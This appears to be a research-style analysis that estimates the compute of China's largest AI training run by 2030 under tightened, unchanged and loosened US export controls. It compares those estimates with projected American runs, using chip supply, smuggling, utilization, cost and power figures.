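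The displayed forecast on a related Metaculus question was that, on 1 January 2030, the largest model from a non-authoritarian country would have used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP more training compute than the largest from an authoritarian one. The difference between Grok 4 and Kimi K3 is already about 15 times that.

The remaining questions are even less informative about China in 2030. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* still showed 77% in May 2025, more than four months after its deadline. RAND's question covers models of at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, but groups China with every other country outside the United States. Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^30 FLOP in China* gave a 34% chance of that before 2035, but had only one trader.

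### Why the forecasts missed

Beijing's decision to ration the H200 caused the largest error in any one part of these forecasts, more than half a million H100e. US policy was also hard to predict. In June 2026 Feith complained that the US government had never addressed Chinese firms' remote access to chips abroad, but the government addressed it five months later. He also described an apparent loophole that let Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy servers full of Blackwell chips. It opened in May 2025, when the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without formally replacing it, and lasted until new guidance appeared on 31 May 2026. A forecast that counted only licensed exports and smuggling would have missed those purchases.

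Forecasters underestimated Huawei's 2025 AI chip output mostly because outsiders learned only gradually how many TSMC dies and how much foreign HBM the company had stockpiled. This error should shrink as the foreign HBM runs out, but CXMT's stockpile of chipmaking tools could still surprise forecasters later in the decade.

Smuggling is even harder to forecast because investigators find much of it years later. The 2023 forecast that Grunewald co-wrote was about 50 times too low for 2025. In early 2025, Blablová and Rahman thought smugglers had probably moved tens of thousands of high-performance chips in 2024. CNAS later estimated 140,000. The Supermicro indictment, which describes the largest known case, came only in March 2026. Forecasts for 2026 also varied widely. IFP assumed that poor enforcement would let smugglers bring in 276,000 B300-equivalents, while Grunewald's forecast allowed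 for at most 48,000.

Some apparent errors come from differences in units. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including enough for 600,000 Ascend 910Cs (RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*). Each 910C contains two dies, so the plan allowed for at most about 1 million chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million. Comparing dies with chips makes the two figures look much closer. The B300-equivalent unit also varies by about a tenth between sources, because IFP assigns the B300 a higher peak speed than Epoch AI does.

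Differences in which chips a forecast counts can matter much more. Grunewald left out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. He noted that the largest cluster ByteDance rents from the American cloud company Oracle in Southeast Asia might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be at least 850,000 H100e, about three-quarters of the compute he expected China to acquire that year.

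### How much error to allow for in 2030

| Forecast | Predicted | Latest estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho, May 2025: Ascends in 2025 | 700,000 | 800,000 | 1.1 times too low |
| US officials, June 2025: Ascends in 2025 | 200,000 at most | 800,000 | 4 times too low |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025: Ascends in 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 | None |
| IFP's low figure, October 2025: Huawei in 2026 | 235,000 H100e | 880,000 H100e | 3.7 times too low |
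| IFP's high figure, October 2025: Huawei in 2026 | 606,000 H100e | 880,000 H100e | 1.5 times too low |
| Grunewald, early 2026: chips acquired in 2026 | 1.1–1.2 million H100e | 1.4–1.7 million H100e | 1.3 times too low |
| AI Futures Project, 2025: China's share through 2027 | 15% | 5–9% at the end of 2026 | About 2 times too high |

The geometric average of these seven errors is a factor of about 1.8. Most of the forecasts looked about a year ahead or less. A training run in 2030 depends largely on the chips in service by the middle of that year, which is three and a half years away. If the errors in successive years were independent, the combined error would grow with the square root of time on a log scale, reaching a factor of 1.8^√3.5 ≈ 3. If forecasters erred in the same direction every year, the factor would be 1.8^3.5 ≈ 8.

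For a forecast of China's total computing power in 2030 that assumes a particular scenario for US and Chinese policy, a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction seems reasonable. If policy follows that scenario, the true figure should fall within this range about two times in three. Assuming a scenario removes some of the error seen in past forecasts, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated Huawei, which is a reason not to use a smaller factor. A forecast that also had to predict policy would need a factor of about five, because permitted imports alone could be anywhere from zero to several million H100e a year.

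An error of a factor of three in either direction would change the middle path for Chinese chipmakers from 12 million H100e by mid-2030 to a range of 4 to 36 million. The low and high paths, at 6 and 25 million, are therefore somewhat too close together. The top of the wider range would require more logic dies than SMIC is likely to make, so a shortfall is more likely than an equally large overshoot.

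The factor of three applies to the national stock of chips. The share of that stock that one developer commits to its largest run is a separate uncertainty, ranging from 1% to 15%. Multiplying the extremes of both ranges would exaggerate the likely spread, because the highest result requires both an unusually large stock and an unusually large share of it going to one run.

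## How large could the largest Chinese run be by 2030 in each scenario?

If US policy stays as it is, the largest Chinese training run by the end of 2030 will probably use around 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 100 times the estimate for Kimi K3. Tighter controls lower the central estimate to about 1.2 × 10^27, and looser ones raise it to about 7 × 10^27. No published forecast gives a FLOP figure for China's largest run in 2030. The estimates here are original and combine the ranges for each source of chips with a judgment about how many chips one developer would commit. Any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of three or four, which is more than the difference between adjacent scenarios.

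### Adding up the chips

About 3.6 million H100e are inside China at the end of 2026. Chinese firms made 2.0 million of these, and the other 1.6 million are foreign. Of the foreign chips, 0.46 million were legally imported and 0.66 million were smuggled in before 2026, while roughly 0.1 million H200s and 0.4 million smuggled chips arrived during 2026.

By mid-2030, some of these chips will have failed, and others will cost more to run than they are worth. Firms that are short of chips have good reason to keep using old ones, so the estimate assumes that they lose or retire only a third, leaving 2.4 million. Assuming no retirements would raise the national total by just 7% in the unchanged scenario.

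In that scenario, Chinese chipmakers follow the middle path and add 10.4 million H100e between the start of 2027 and mid-2030. Permitted imports add 0.9 million over three years, since Nvidia is not shipping now and may not resume before mid-2027. Smugglers bring in 0.4 million a year for three and a half years, or 1.4 million. Chinese firms can also use 1.5 million H100e in data centers abroad. The total is

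2.4 + 10.4 + 0.9 + 1.4 + 1.5 = 16.6 million H100e.

| Source (million H100e usable in mid-2030) | Tightened | Unchanged | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in China at the end of 2026, less a third | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Chinese production, 2027 to mid-2030 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| Permitted imports | 0 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Offshore compute | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| **Total** | **6.9** | **16.6** | **25.2** |

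The tightened column uses the low path for Chinese production, which may exaggerate the effect of new controls, given CXMT's stockpile of chipmaking tools.

Two figures in the loosened column include a deduction. Each H100e imported could reduce Chinese production by up to a quarter of an H100e. The table assumes an eighth, which removes 1.1 million. Chinese firms would also pay for imported and rented chips from the same budgets, so the table counts only half of the growth in offshore compute from 1.5 to 6 million.

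### From the national total to one run

At the middle share of 4%, the largest run in the unchanged scenario would use about 664,000 H100e for 100 days. Offshore chips count toward the total because a developer can move experiments and foreign customers onto them, which frees chips in China for the run. Smuggled chips, graphics cards and older Ascends can help in the same way. The estimate does not assume that a developer would join chips in Johor and Inner Mongolia into one cluster, since they would be of different makes and Washington could cut off the ones in Johor halfway through the run.

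The cluster would consist of recent Chinese chips, probably Ascends. On the middle path, China makes about 5.7 million H100e in the year to mid-2030, so the run would need about 12% of that year's output. Huawei has already put a similar share of one chip model at a single site, though on a smaller scale. Cottier and Bye estimate that its Horinger campus had taken 11% of all the Ascend 910Cs sold in time to be installed by August 2026.

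An outside customer might find that harder. DeepSeek may have to wait more than a year for the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs it wants, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). Huawei has other customers to supply and wants to try some exports. A developer planning a very large run for 2030 would probably have to reserve its chips by 2028 or 2029.

The remaining input is utilization, which is probably about 20% on a large Ascend cluster today. A reasonable central assumption for 2030 is 25%. Heavier use of Ascends should help Huawei improve its software, and Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may also share more about their model designs with Huawei than secretive Western companies would with a supplier.

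The size of the cluster makes this harder. Huawei's Atlas 960 system, due in late 2027, will link 15,488 chips in one high-speed group. The Ascend 970 should equal about 2 H100e, so the run would need some 330,000 of them, or 21 groups of that size. Epoch AI notes that even within a group, messages between distant chips have to pass through shared links that may be congested. An assumption much above 25% would therefore need evidence from a large run, and nobody has published any yet.

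The central estimate for the unchanged scenario is

664,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.25 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

A developer could instead train abroad on Nvidia chips, at about 40% utilization. But a 200 MW site, the average size in Malaysia, would allow only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, half as much as the Ascend run in China.

Most of the projected growth since Kimi K3 comes from using a larger share of the national chip stock for the largest run. That share grows about 60-fold, from less than 0.1% to 4%, while the stock itself grows threefold between the end of 2026 and mid-2030. The estimate therefore depends more on developers' choices than on chip supply.

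### Results for the three scenarios

The tightened scenario uses the same share and utilization. In the loosened scenario, the developer would have enough imported Nvidia chips for the whole cluster, so the calculation uses 40% utilization.

The low and high results are meant to contain the true figure about two times in three, if policy follows the scenario. Past forecasts suggest a factor of three for the national stock. The range for the share, 1% to 15%, combines three unfavorable or three favorable judgments, so it is closer to a nine-in-ten range. A two-in-three range would be roughly 1.7% to 9%, or a factor of 2.3 either way. Utilization adds a factor of about 1.3. If these errors are independent, they combine to

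exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 2.3)² + (ln 1.3)²)) ≈ 4.

The low results are a quarter of the middle ones, while the high results are only three times the middle ones because a developer would run into limits on money or chips beyond that point.

| Scenario | Low (FLOP) | Middle (FLOP) | High (FLOP) | Cluster in the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 0.28 million H100e |
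| Unchanged | 7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^27 | 8.5 × 10^27 | 0.66 million H100e |
| Loosened | 1.7 × 10^27 | 6.9 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^28 | 1.0 million H100e |

The middle result for the loosened scenario is about six times as large as the one for the tightened scenario, but results within each scenario span a twelvefold range. A bold developer under tight controls could therefore complete a larger run than a cautious one under loose controls.

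A developer might also respond to tighter controls by doubling its share to 8%. That would raise the middle result for the tightened scenario to 2.4 × 10^27, close to the middle result for unchanged policy.

### Could a developer pay for the cluster?

In the unchanged scenario, 664,000 H100e of Chinese chips would cost $53 billion at today's $80,000 per H100e, or $27 billion if that price halves. ByteDance could afford either from a yearly capital budget of $100 billion. Tencent or Alibaba could afford only the lower price, and only by spending most of a year's budget on one cluster. The high result needs 2 million H100e, which would cost $160 billion at today's price or $80 billion at the lower one, so it depends on Chinese chips becoming much cheaper.

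In the tightened scenario, where chip supply is a tighter limit than money, the high result would require ByteDance to use about a quarter of all the chips on the low path from 2028 to mid-2030 for one run.

The middle cluster in the loosened scenario would cost about $32 billion at American prices. For the high result, a developer would need 3 million H100e costing $97 billion, nearly all of ByteDance's possible budget. If the US allowed only H200s, the same budget would limit the run to about 9.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

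### Could one site hold it?

Computing equipment at Horinger needs about 2.1 kW per H100e. At that rate, the unchanged cluster would draw 1.4 GW, or 0.7 GW if newer Ascends do twice as much work per watt. DeepSeek is designing its site in Inner Mongolia for about a gigawatt, so a single campus large enough for the cluster is conceivable.

The Horinger campus might grow that large. Epoch AI cites an unconfirmed report that it could eventually have up to 50 buildings. The five buildings in Epoch's current projection average about 28,000 H100e each, so the run would need 24 of them, or fewer if Huawei filled them with better chips.

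Going from Horinger's expected 104,000 H100e at the end of 2026 to 664,000 by mid-2030 would take one doubling every 16 months, which would not be unusually fast. Epoch AI finds that the record for the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Official plans are less ambitious. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants more clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips by 2030, including some with 100,000 or more, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 chips in June 2026. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 970s would equal about 200,000 H100e, and one of 100,000 Ascend 980s would equal about 400,000.

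A cluster at the upper end would be large enough for the middle run in the tightened scenario. In the unchanged scenario, the developer would need a larger cluster or would have to link two or three clusters of that size, which would be somewhat less efficient. If the developer were limited to a single site of 400,000 H100e, its largest run would be 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

The loosened scenario's million H100e of Nvidia chips would need around 0.9 GW and be slightly smaller than Colossus 2 is now. A single site for the high result would be several times as large as anything known to be under construction in China, so that run would almost certainly have to be split across several sites.

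### Which inputs matter most?

The table changes one input at a time in the unchanged scenario, where the middle result is 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Input | Lower value | Result (10^27 FLOP) | Higher value | Result (10^27 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in one run | 1% | 0.7 | 15% | 11 |
| Chinese production, mainly the HBM ramp | Low path | 1.7 | High path | 5.0 |
| Utilization | 15% | 1.7 | 40% | 4.5 |
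| Permitted imports | None | 2.7 | 9 million H100e, with the run on Nvidia chips | 6.8 |
| Length of run | 100 days | 2.8 | Nine months | 6.1 |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit | 1.4 | 8-bit | 2.8 |
| Offshore compute | None | 2.6 | 6 million H100e | 3.6 |

The share of China's chip stock used in a single run matters most by a wide margin, and the evidence for it is the weakest. ChinaTalk estimated that all AI training in China used 128,000 H100e, less than 5% of the national stock, which is one reason to prefer a lower share. By that measure, a run using 4% of the stock would take almost as many chips as the whole country was using for training. But ChinaTalk's estimate was scaled up from DeepSeek's V3, so it is weak evidence about a company with ByteDance's budget.

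The high path for memory production yields almost six times as many new chips as the low path, but the largest run grows only about threefold because other sources supply more than a third of the unchanged total. A six-month delay on the middle path would reduce the run to about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Chip designers could also make more chips from the same supply of memory by putting less on each one. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB for its Rubin Ultra chip, down from the 1 TB in early reports. Huawei could do the same, but it would then need more logic dies, and SMIC's capacity might become the limit.

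Importing nine million H100e from Nvidia would increase China's total compute by about half. It would also let the developer move its largest run off Ascends, and the higher utilization would multiply the run's size by another 1.6. If the run stayed on Ascends, the same imports would raise it only to 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

A nine-month run would have to start by early April 2030 to finish that year. If installation takes three months, the developer could use only chips delivered by the end of 2029, about 13.3 million H100e nationally. Running 4% of those chips for 270 days would still complete more than twice as many operations as the 100-day run, but it would occupy 40% of the developer's research chips for most of a year.

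The choice between 16-bit and lower-precision arithmetic affects the FLOP count more than the quality of the resulting model. Sixteen-bit operations are more precise, so a 16-bit run with half as many operations may produce a model that is more than half as good. Offshore compute has a modest effect because this calculation assumes it only frees other chips, but it would matter more if the developer trained abroad.

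### If Washington loosens and Beijing refuses

In one scenario, the US allows large chip sales and unrestricted rental of offshore chips, but China still limits imports to about 100,000 H200s a year and refuses the graphics cards. Imports then add only 0.3 million H100e by mid-2030. Smuggling continues at the same rate because Chinese firms still can't get the chips they want through official channels.

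The result depends on whether Beijing also discourages renting. If it does, and offshore compute stays at 1.5 million H100e, the national total is 16.0 million. The largest run would be about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, almost the same as if Washington had changed nothing.

Beijing has so far tolerated rental abroad while restricting imports. If it continued to do so, offshore compute could reach the full 6 million H100e, because firms would not be spending the same money on imported chips. The national total would be

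2.4 + 10.4 + 0.3 + 1.4 + 6.0 = 20.5 million H100e,

and 4% of it would be 820,000. As a cluster of Ascends in China, that would support a run of 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The same number of Nvidia chips abroad could perform 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP. But a developer with a quarter of China's offshore compute would have to put more than half of its offshore chips into one run. The site would draw about 0.7 GW, more than three times the Malaysian average. A more plausible foreign site with 400,000 H100e would allow 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, less than the Ascend run in China. The central estimate is therefore 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, only a quarter above the unchanged scenario.

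### Comparison with published projections

China's industry ministry is planning for less computing power than the unchanged scenario implies. Its 2030 target is 9,800 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing capacity", up from 2,185 in June 2026, where one EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. If the ministry counts 16-bit operations, which fits other estimates of the Chinese stock better, the target equals 9.9 million H100e. That is between the 6.8 million H100e projected to be in China by mid-2030 under tightened controls and the 15.1 million under unchanged controls. A run using 4% of the target capacity would reach 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

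The target looks easy to beat. TechNode reports that capacity rose 177% in the year to June 2026. Reaching 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030 would take growth of only 40% a year. The target may be low because officials often prefer targets they are sure to meet, or because planners expect the chip shortage to last. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that an earlier official goal of 300 exaflops for a national computing network might have been "a calculated feint" to avoid provoking Washington.

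More computing capacity does not necessarily mean larger training runs. A report by the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur attributes the surge in computing power to AI agents and the tokens they consume, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026). If agents keep driving demand, developers will have to use much of the new hardware to serve customers.

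Morgan Stanley's forecast points to an even smaller Chinese chip industry. The bank expects the country's AI chip market to grow from $6 billion in 2024 to $51 billion in 2030, according to Index.vn. At $20,000 per H100e, half the price assumed for an Ascend 950DT, $51 billion would buy about 2.6 million H100e, compared with 8 million produced that year on the middle path. But the forecast already looks out of date, since three Chinese companies may spend more in 2026 than the bank expected the country's whole cloud industry to spend in 2030.

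The most detailed high-end projection is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. It projects that the world will have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 and that China will use about 13% of them, with nine-tenths of China's share, or about 12 million H100e, going to a unified effort to build advanced AI. Dean gives no figure for a Chinese training run. If the effort devoted 20% of its chips to one run, the share Dean expects the leading American company to devote to all its training at that point, it could complete 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. That is nearly six times the middle result for the unchanged scenario, and three years earlier.

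The gap comes from committing 2.4 million H100e to one run instead of 0.66 million, and from assuming that they work as efficiently as a good Nvidia cluster. The total stock is smaller, at 12 million H100e compared with 16.6 million in the unchanged scenario. Dean's forecast for the end of 2026, 13% of 40 million H100e, is close to China's actual stock because he underestimated the world's total and overestimated China's share. But the timing is also doubtful, since reaching 12 million or more by the end of 2027 would require Chinese compute to more than double in a year when Huawei's foreign memory is running out.

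CSIS gives cluster sizes instead of FLOP. It argues that the number of chips in a single cluster matters more than the national total. It says China could match American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 AI chips, and perhaps 1 million, but would fall behind once a single model needed several million. The 330,000 Ascend 970s in the unchanged scenario are near the bottom of that range, but CSIS counts chips without adjusting for their performance. More than half of the 4.6 million chips it expected China to have by the end of 2025 were Nvidia models with reduced performance. Similarly, 330,000 Ascends would do much less training than 330,000 chips in a new American cluster.

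The Chinese cluster in the unchanged scenario would cost roughly $18 billion to $36 billion, excluding buildings. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the world's largest run from the money invested in its cluster, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. The cluster's hardware costs $200 billion by 2030 in the median projection, while investment levels off at $30 billion in the conservative one because progress disappoints. The largest Chinese developer would therefore spend about as much as the world leader in the conservative projection.

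Extrapolating from past Chinese models gives a somewhat higher result. Training compute grew about 3.5-fold a year between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3, and at that rate it would reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2030. The middle result for the unchanged scenario implies growth of just under threefold a year. Slower growth seems likely because the national stock grows by about 40% a year in that scenario, and developers can raise their share of it only so far. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and developers may have trained larger ones without disclosing it. Epoch AI, which compared 49 leading Chinese language models with 60 from other countries, warns that its coverage of the Chinese models may be worse.

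## How would these runs compare with the largest American ones?

The largest American training run by the end of 2030 will probably use around 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 40 times the middle estimate for China if US policy stays as it is. Colossus 2 could already complete a run of about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly three times that Chinese estimate for 2030, if its users devoted the whole site to one model for 100 days at 40% utilization.

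### The 2024 projection and what has changed

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It examined four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the minimum time a large model needs to process each batch of data. Power seemed likely to be the first limit that training runs would reach.

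The calculation started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. A run 5,000 times as large would need only about 200 times as much power, or 6 GW, because the study projected that chips would become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double the work done per watt, and runs would last three times as long. Llama trained for 72 days, so the 2030 run would take about 216 days. The Chinese estimates assume 100-day runs, and in that time the same cluster would complete about 9 × 10^28 FLOP.

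American AI data centers have grown much faster than the study expected. Its central estimate for their capacity in 2030 was about 30 GW, up from 3 GW in North America at the end of 2023. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, it has about 39 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the 2025 mix of Nvidia chips at about 945 H100e per megawatt, so those chips would need around 40 GW once installed, or somewhat less because newer chips are more efficient.

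The study was more generous about how much of this capacity one run could use. It assumed the largest company would hold a third of American AI capacity and put 80% of it into a single run, or 26% of the national total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used for research and customers as well as final runs. Even so, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e equaled about 60% of ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese developers.

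The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites forecasts that the largest runs could use 125 times as much computation by 2030 before shortages of power, chips or training data stopped them. Multiplying the estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 by 125 gives 6 × 10^28 FLOP. The report also notes that the recent trend of about fivefold growth a year would produce a 3,000-fold increase by 2030. Starting from Grok 4, that would be 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, and a 100-day run of that size would need almost 70 GW even with the more efficient chips assumed below.

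### An American cluster in 2030

By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, equals 2.53 H100e and needs about 2.1 kW, including its share of the power for the server and other computing equipment. A gigawatt therefore supports about 1.2 million H100e. The 2024 study found that peak speed per watt had improved 1.28-fold a year since 2010. Four more years at that rate would bring the figure to 3.2 million H100e per gigawatt for Feynman, the Nvidia generation due in 2028. That estimate may be too low, because Nvidia claims that Rubin, the generation before Feynman, delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, though chipmakers tend to choose favorable workloads for such claims.

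A 5 GW cluster of these chips would hold 16 million H100e and could complete

16,000,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP.

The 5 GW figure is a compromise between what chip supply and power supply would allow. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, slightly more than doubling each year. If other makers keep pace, world output would reach about 139 million in 2028. Suppose AI capital spending then grows 30% a year and each dollar keeps buying 30% more computing power every year, as it has historically. With three-quarters of the supply, the United States would have about 490 million H100e by mid-2030. A run using 4% of that, the same share as in the Chinese estimates, would take 19.5 million H100e and 6 GW.

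However, 490 million H100e would need at least 150 GW, almost a third of the 477 GW that American power stations produced on average in 2023. If an electricity shortage limited American AI data centers to 100 GW, 4% of that would be 4 GW.

Recent growth is even less sustainable. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continued until mid-2030, the chips added in the United States would need about 300 GW of power. Growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

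| American case | Power | Chips (million H100e) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 GW | 4.8 | 3.3 × 10^28 |
| Middle | 5 GW | 16 | 1.1 × 10^29 |
| High | 12 GW | 38 | 2.6 × 10^29 |

The low case requires little growth after 2028, since Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100e by January of that year. The high case uses as much power for one run as OpenAI may have in total at the end of 2027, if "low double-digit" gigawatts in its internal forecast means about 12. Such a run would almost certainly have to span several sites. The 9 GW cluster that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected for June 2030 falls between the middle and high cases, at 2.0 × 10^29 FLOP.

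If the cost per H100e falls from $32,000 in line with the historical trend, the middle cluster would cost about $200 billion, including buildings. Spending on that scale no longer requires a government program. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* considered a national project with $244 billion a year, the same share of GDP as the Apollo program at its peak. Three years of that budget would buy a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice as much in 8-bit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are together spending about three times that annual budget in 2026, although the money also goes to many things besides training.

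### Ratios and years of delay

Growing from Grok 4 in mid-2025 to the middle American case at the end of 2030 takes an increase of about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the delay in years is

ln(American run ÷ Chinese run) ÷ ln(2.7).

The table compares each American case with the middle Chinese result.

| Scenario for China | Ratio, low American case | Ratio, middle case | Ratio, high case | Delay in the middle case |
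|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 28 | 92 | 220 | 4.6 years |
| Unchanged | 12 | 39 | 93 | 3.7 years |
| Loosened | 5 | 16 | 38 | 2.8 years |

The American forecast affects the delay much less than it affects the ratio. In the unchanged scenario, the delay is 3.2 years in the low American case and 4.0 in the high one, because when American runs grow more slowly, a smaller ratio still represents several years of growth. Uncertainty about Chinese runs affects the delay more. In the same scenario, the delay behind the middle American case falls from 5.2 years at the low end of the Chinese range (7 × 10^26 FLOP) to 2.6 years at the high end (8.5 × 10^27 FLOP).

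The dates when American sites became large enough for each projected Chinese run provide a check that doesn't require a growth forecast. If export controls stay unchanged, the Chinese run would need about 415,000 H100e at 40% utilization. By Epoch AI's estimates, the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed that size in December 2025. A 100-day run there could have finished by early April 2026, 4.7 years before the Chinese deadline. The same method gives a lead of 5.6 years if controls are tightened, based on Colossus 1, and 4.2 years if they are loosened, based on Colossus 2.

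These delays are about a year longer than those in the table, probably because American developers have not devoted their largest sites entirely to single runs. Epoch AI cautions that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster.

### A smaller run is not an equally outdated model

A delay of this length already exists. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, took about as much computation to train as OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Yet Kimi K3 is clearly more capable than models from 2023. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, include the leading Chinese ones. They trailed the best closed models by only four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

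Better training methods account for much of the difference. Bengio and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. If it falls threefold a year, the unchanged Chinese run in 2030 would perform as well as a run almost 60 times as large that used methods from 3.7 years earlier. American developers will have the better methods too, so they will keep their 39-fold advantage in any given year. How much that advantage matters depends on how quickly the returns to larger runs diminish and on whether Chinese developers can keep learning from American models.

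### What could narrow the gap?

American investors could lose patience with the spending. In June 2026, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI and Anthropic can still increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can no longer do this, Epoch AI argues, quadrupling it every year would require total AI spending to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

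The middle case already assumes much slower growth than that. If investment in hardware for the largest cluster leveled off at $30 billion, as in Epoch AI's conservative projection from 2025, the American run would be about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP and the ratio in the unchanged scenario would fall to about 8. A slump that severe would probably reduce Chinese spending too.

Electricity could have a smaller but still large effect. If all American AI data centers had 60 GW between them, a run using 4% of that capacity would reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 19 times the unchanged Chinese projection. The 2024 study was fairly optimistic that developers could remove such a limit. It estimated that the power infrastructure for a large run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that developers could add gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to. For a run in 2030, they would have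 to make most of those decisions by 2027.

Memory is scarce for Nvidia too. Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 assumes the Rubin Ultra chip carries 256 GB of HBM. If Nvidia used the 1 TB described in early reports, the same memory supply would be enough for only a quarter as many chips. If memory shortages halved the supply of new chips to the United States from 2027 on, the American run would be about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 25 times the size of the Chinese one.

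More Chinese memory would narrow the gap in computing power less than the gap in memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, counting only Huawei's domestic supply, will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from 2.7-fold to ninefold.

Chip exports narrow the gap almost entirely by enlarging the Chinese run. The 9 million H100e that China imports in the loosened scenario are 1.5% of world production between 2027 and mid-2030. If all of them came out of American supply, the American stock would be 2% smaller. The loss would be proportionally larger in 2027, when 3 million H100e would be about 4% of world output. The loosened ratio of 16 is much higher than the Institute for Progress's ratios for unrestricted sales in 2026 because those ratios are based on the assumption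 that China would buy a large part of that year's chips.

The loosened estimate may somewhat understate the largest Chinese run, because it keeps imports at 3 million H100e a year while chips become cheaper for American firms. If China's $50 billion a year also bought 30% more each year, imports would total about 18 million H100e by mid-2030. The largest Chinese run would then reach 9 × 10^27 FLOP, and the ratio would fall to 12.

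### If experiments and serving matter more

In the unchanged case, a Chinese developer could cut the ratio of the largest American run to the largest Chinese one from 39 to about 10 by committing 15% of its country's chip stock to one run while American developers stayed at 4%. That would leave it few chips for the experiments and other preparation that Denain and Wu found take up most of a developer's research computing.

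The national totals are a better guide to that kind of work than the largest runs. If a 5 GW run uses 4% of American capacity, the United States has about 400 million H100e, 24 times as many as Chinese developers have in the unchanged scenario. The gap should be narrower for serving users and reinforcement learning, because both depend heavily on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM in 2028 will provide about 1% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's output that year, but 3.2% of its memory bandwidth.

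National chip totals will matter more if AI systems take over much of AI research, because the chips running those systems would then be used for research too. Bengio and colleagues find experts divided on how much this would speed up progress. China can make up for a smaller total in a single training run by concentrating its chips, but that would not work for AI research, since many AI agents would use all the chips available.

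### Could China overtake the United States after 2030?

The case that China could catch up combines two predictions, that Chinese firms will master EUV lithography and that American firms will run into power shortages that China avoids. Both are possible, but the starting gap is large. On the middle path, China makes about 8 million H100e in 2030. Even if Nvidia's output stayed at nearly 100 million a year from 2028 on, and China doubled its output every year after 2030, China would not overtake Nvidia until about 2034. If Nvidia's output instead grew 30% a year, China would overtake it in about 2037. On the high path, where China makes 23 million H100e in 2030, the two dates would be about 2032 and 2035. China's total stock would take longer to catch up than its yearly output, and Nvidia is not the only American supplier.

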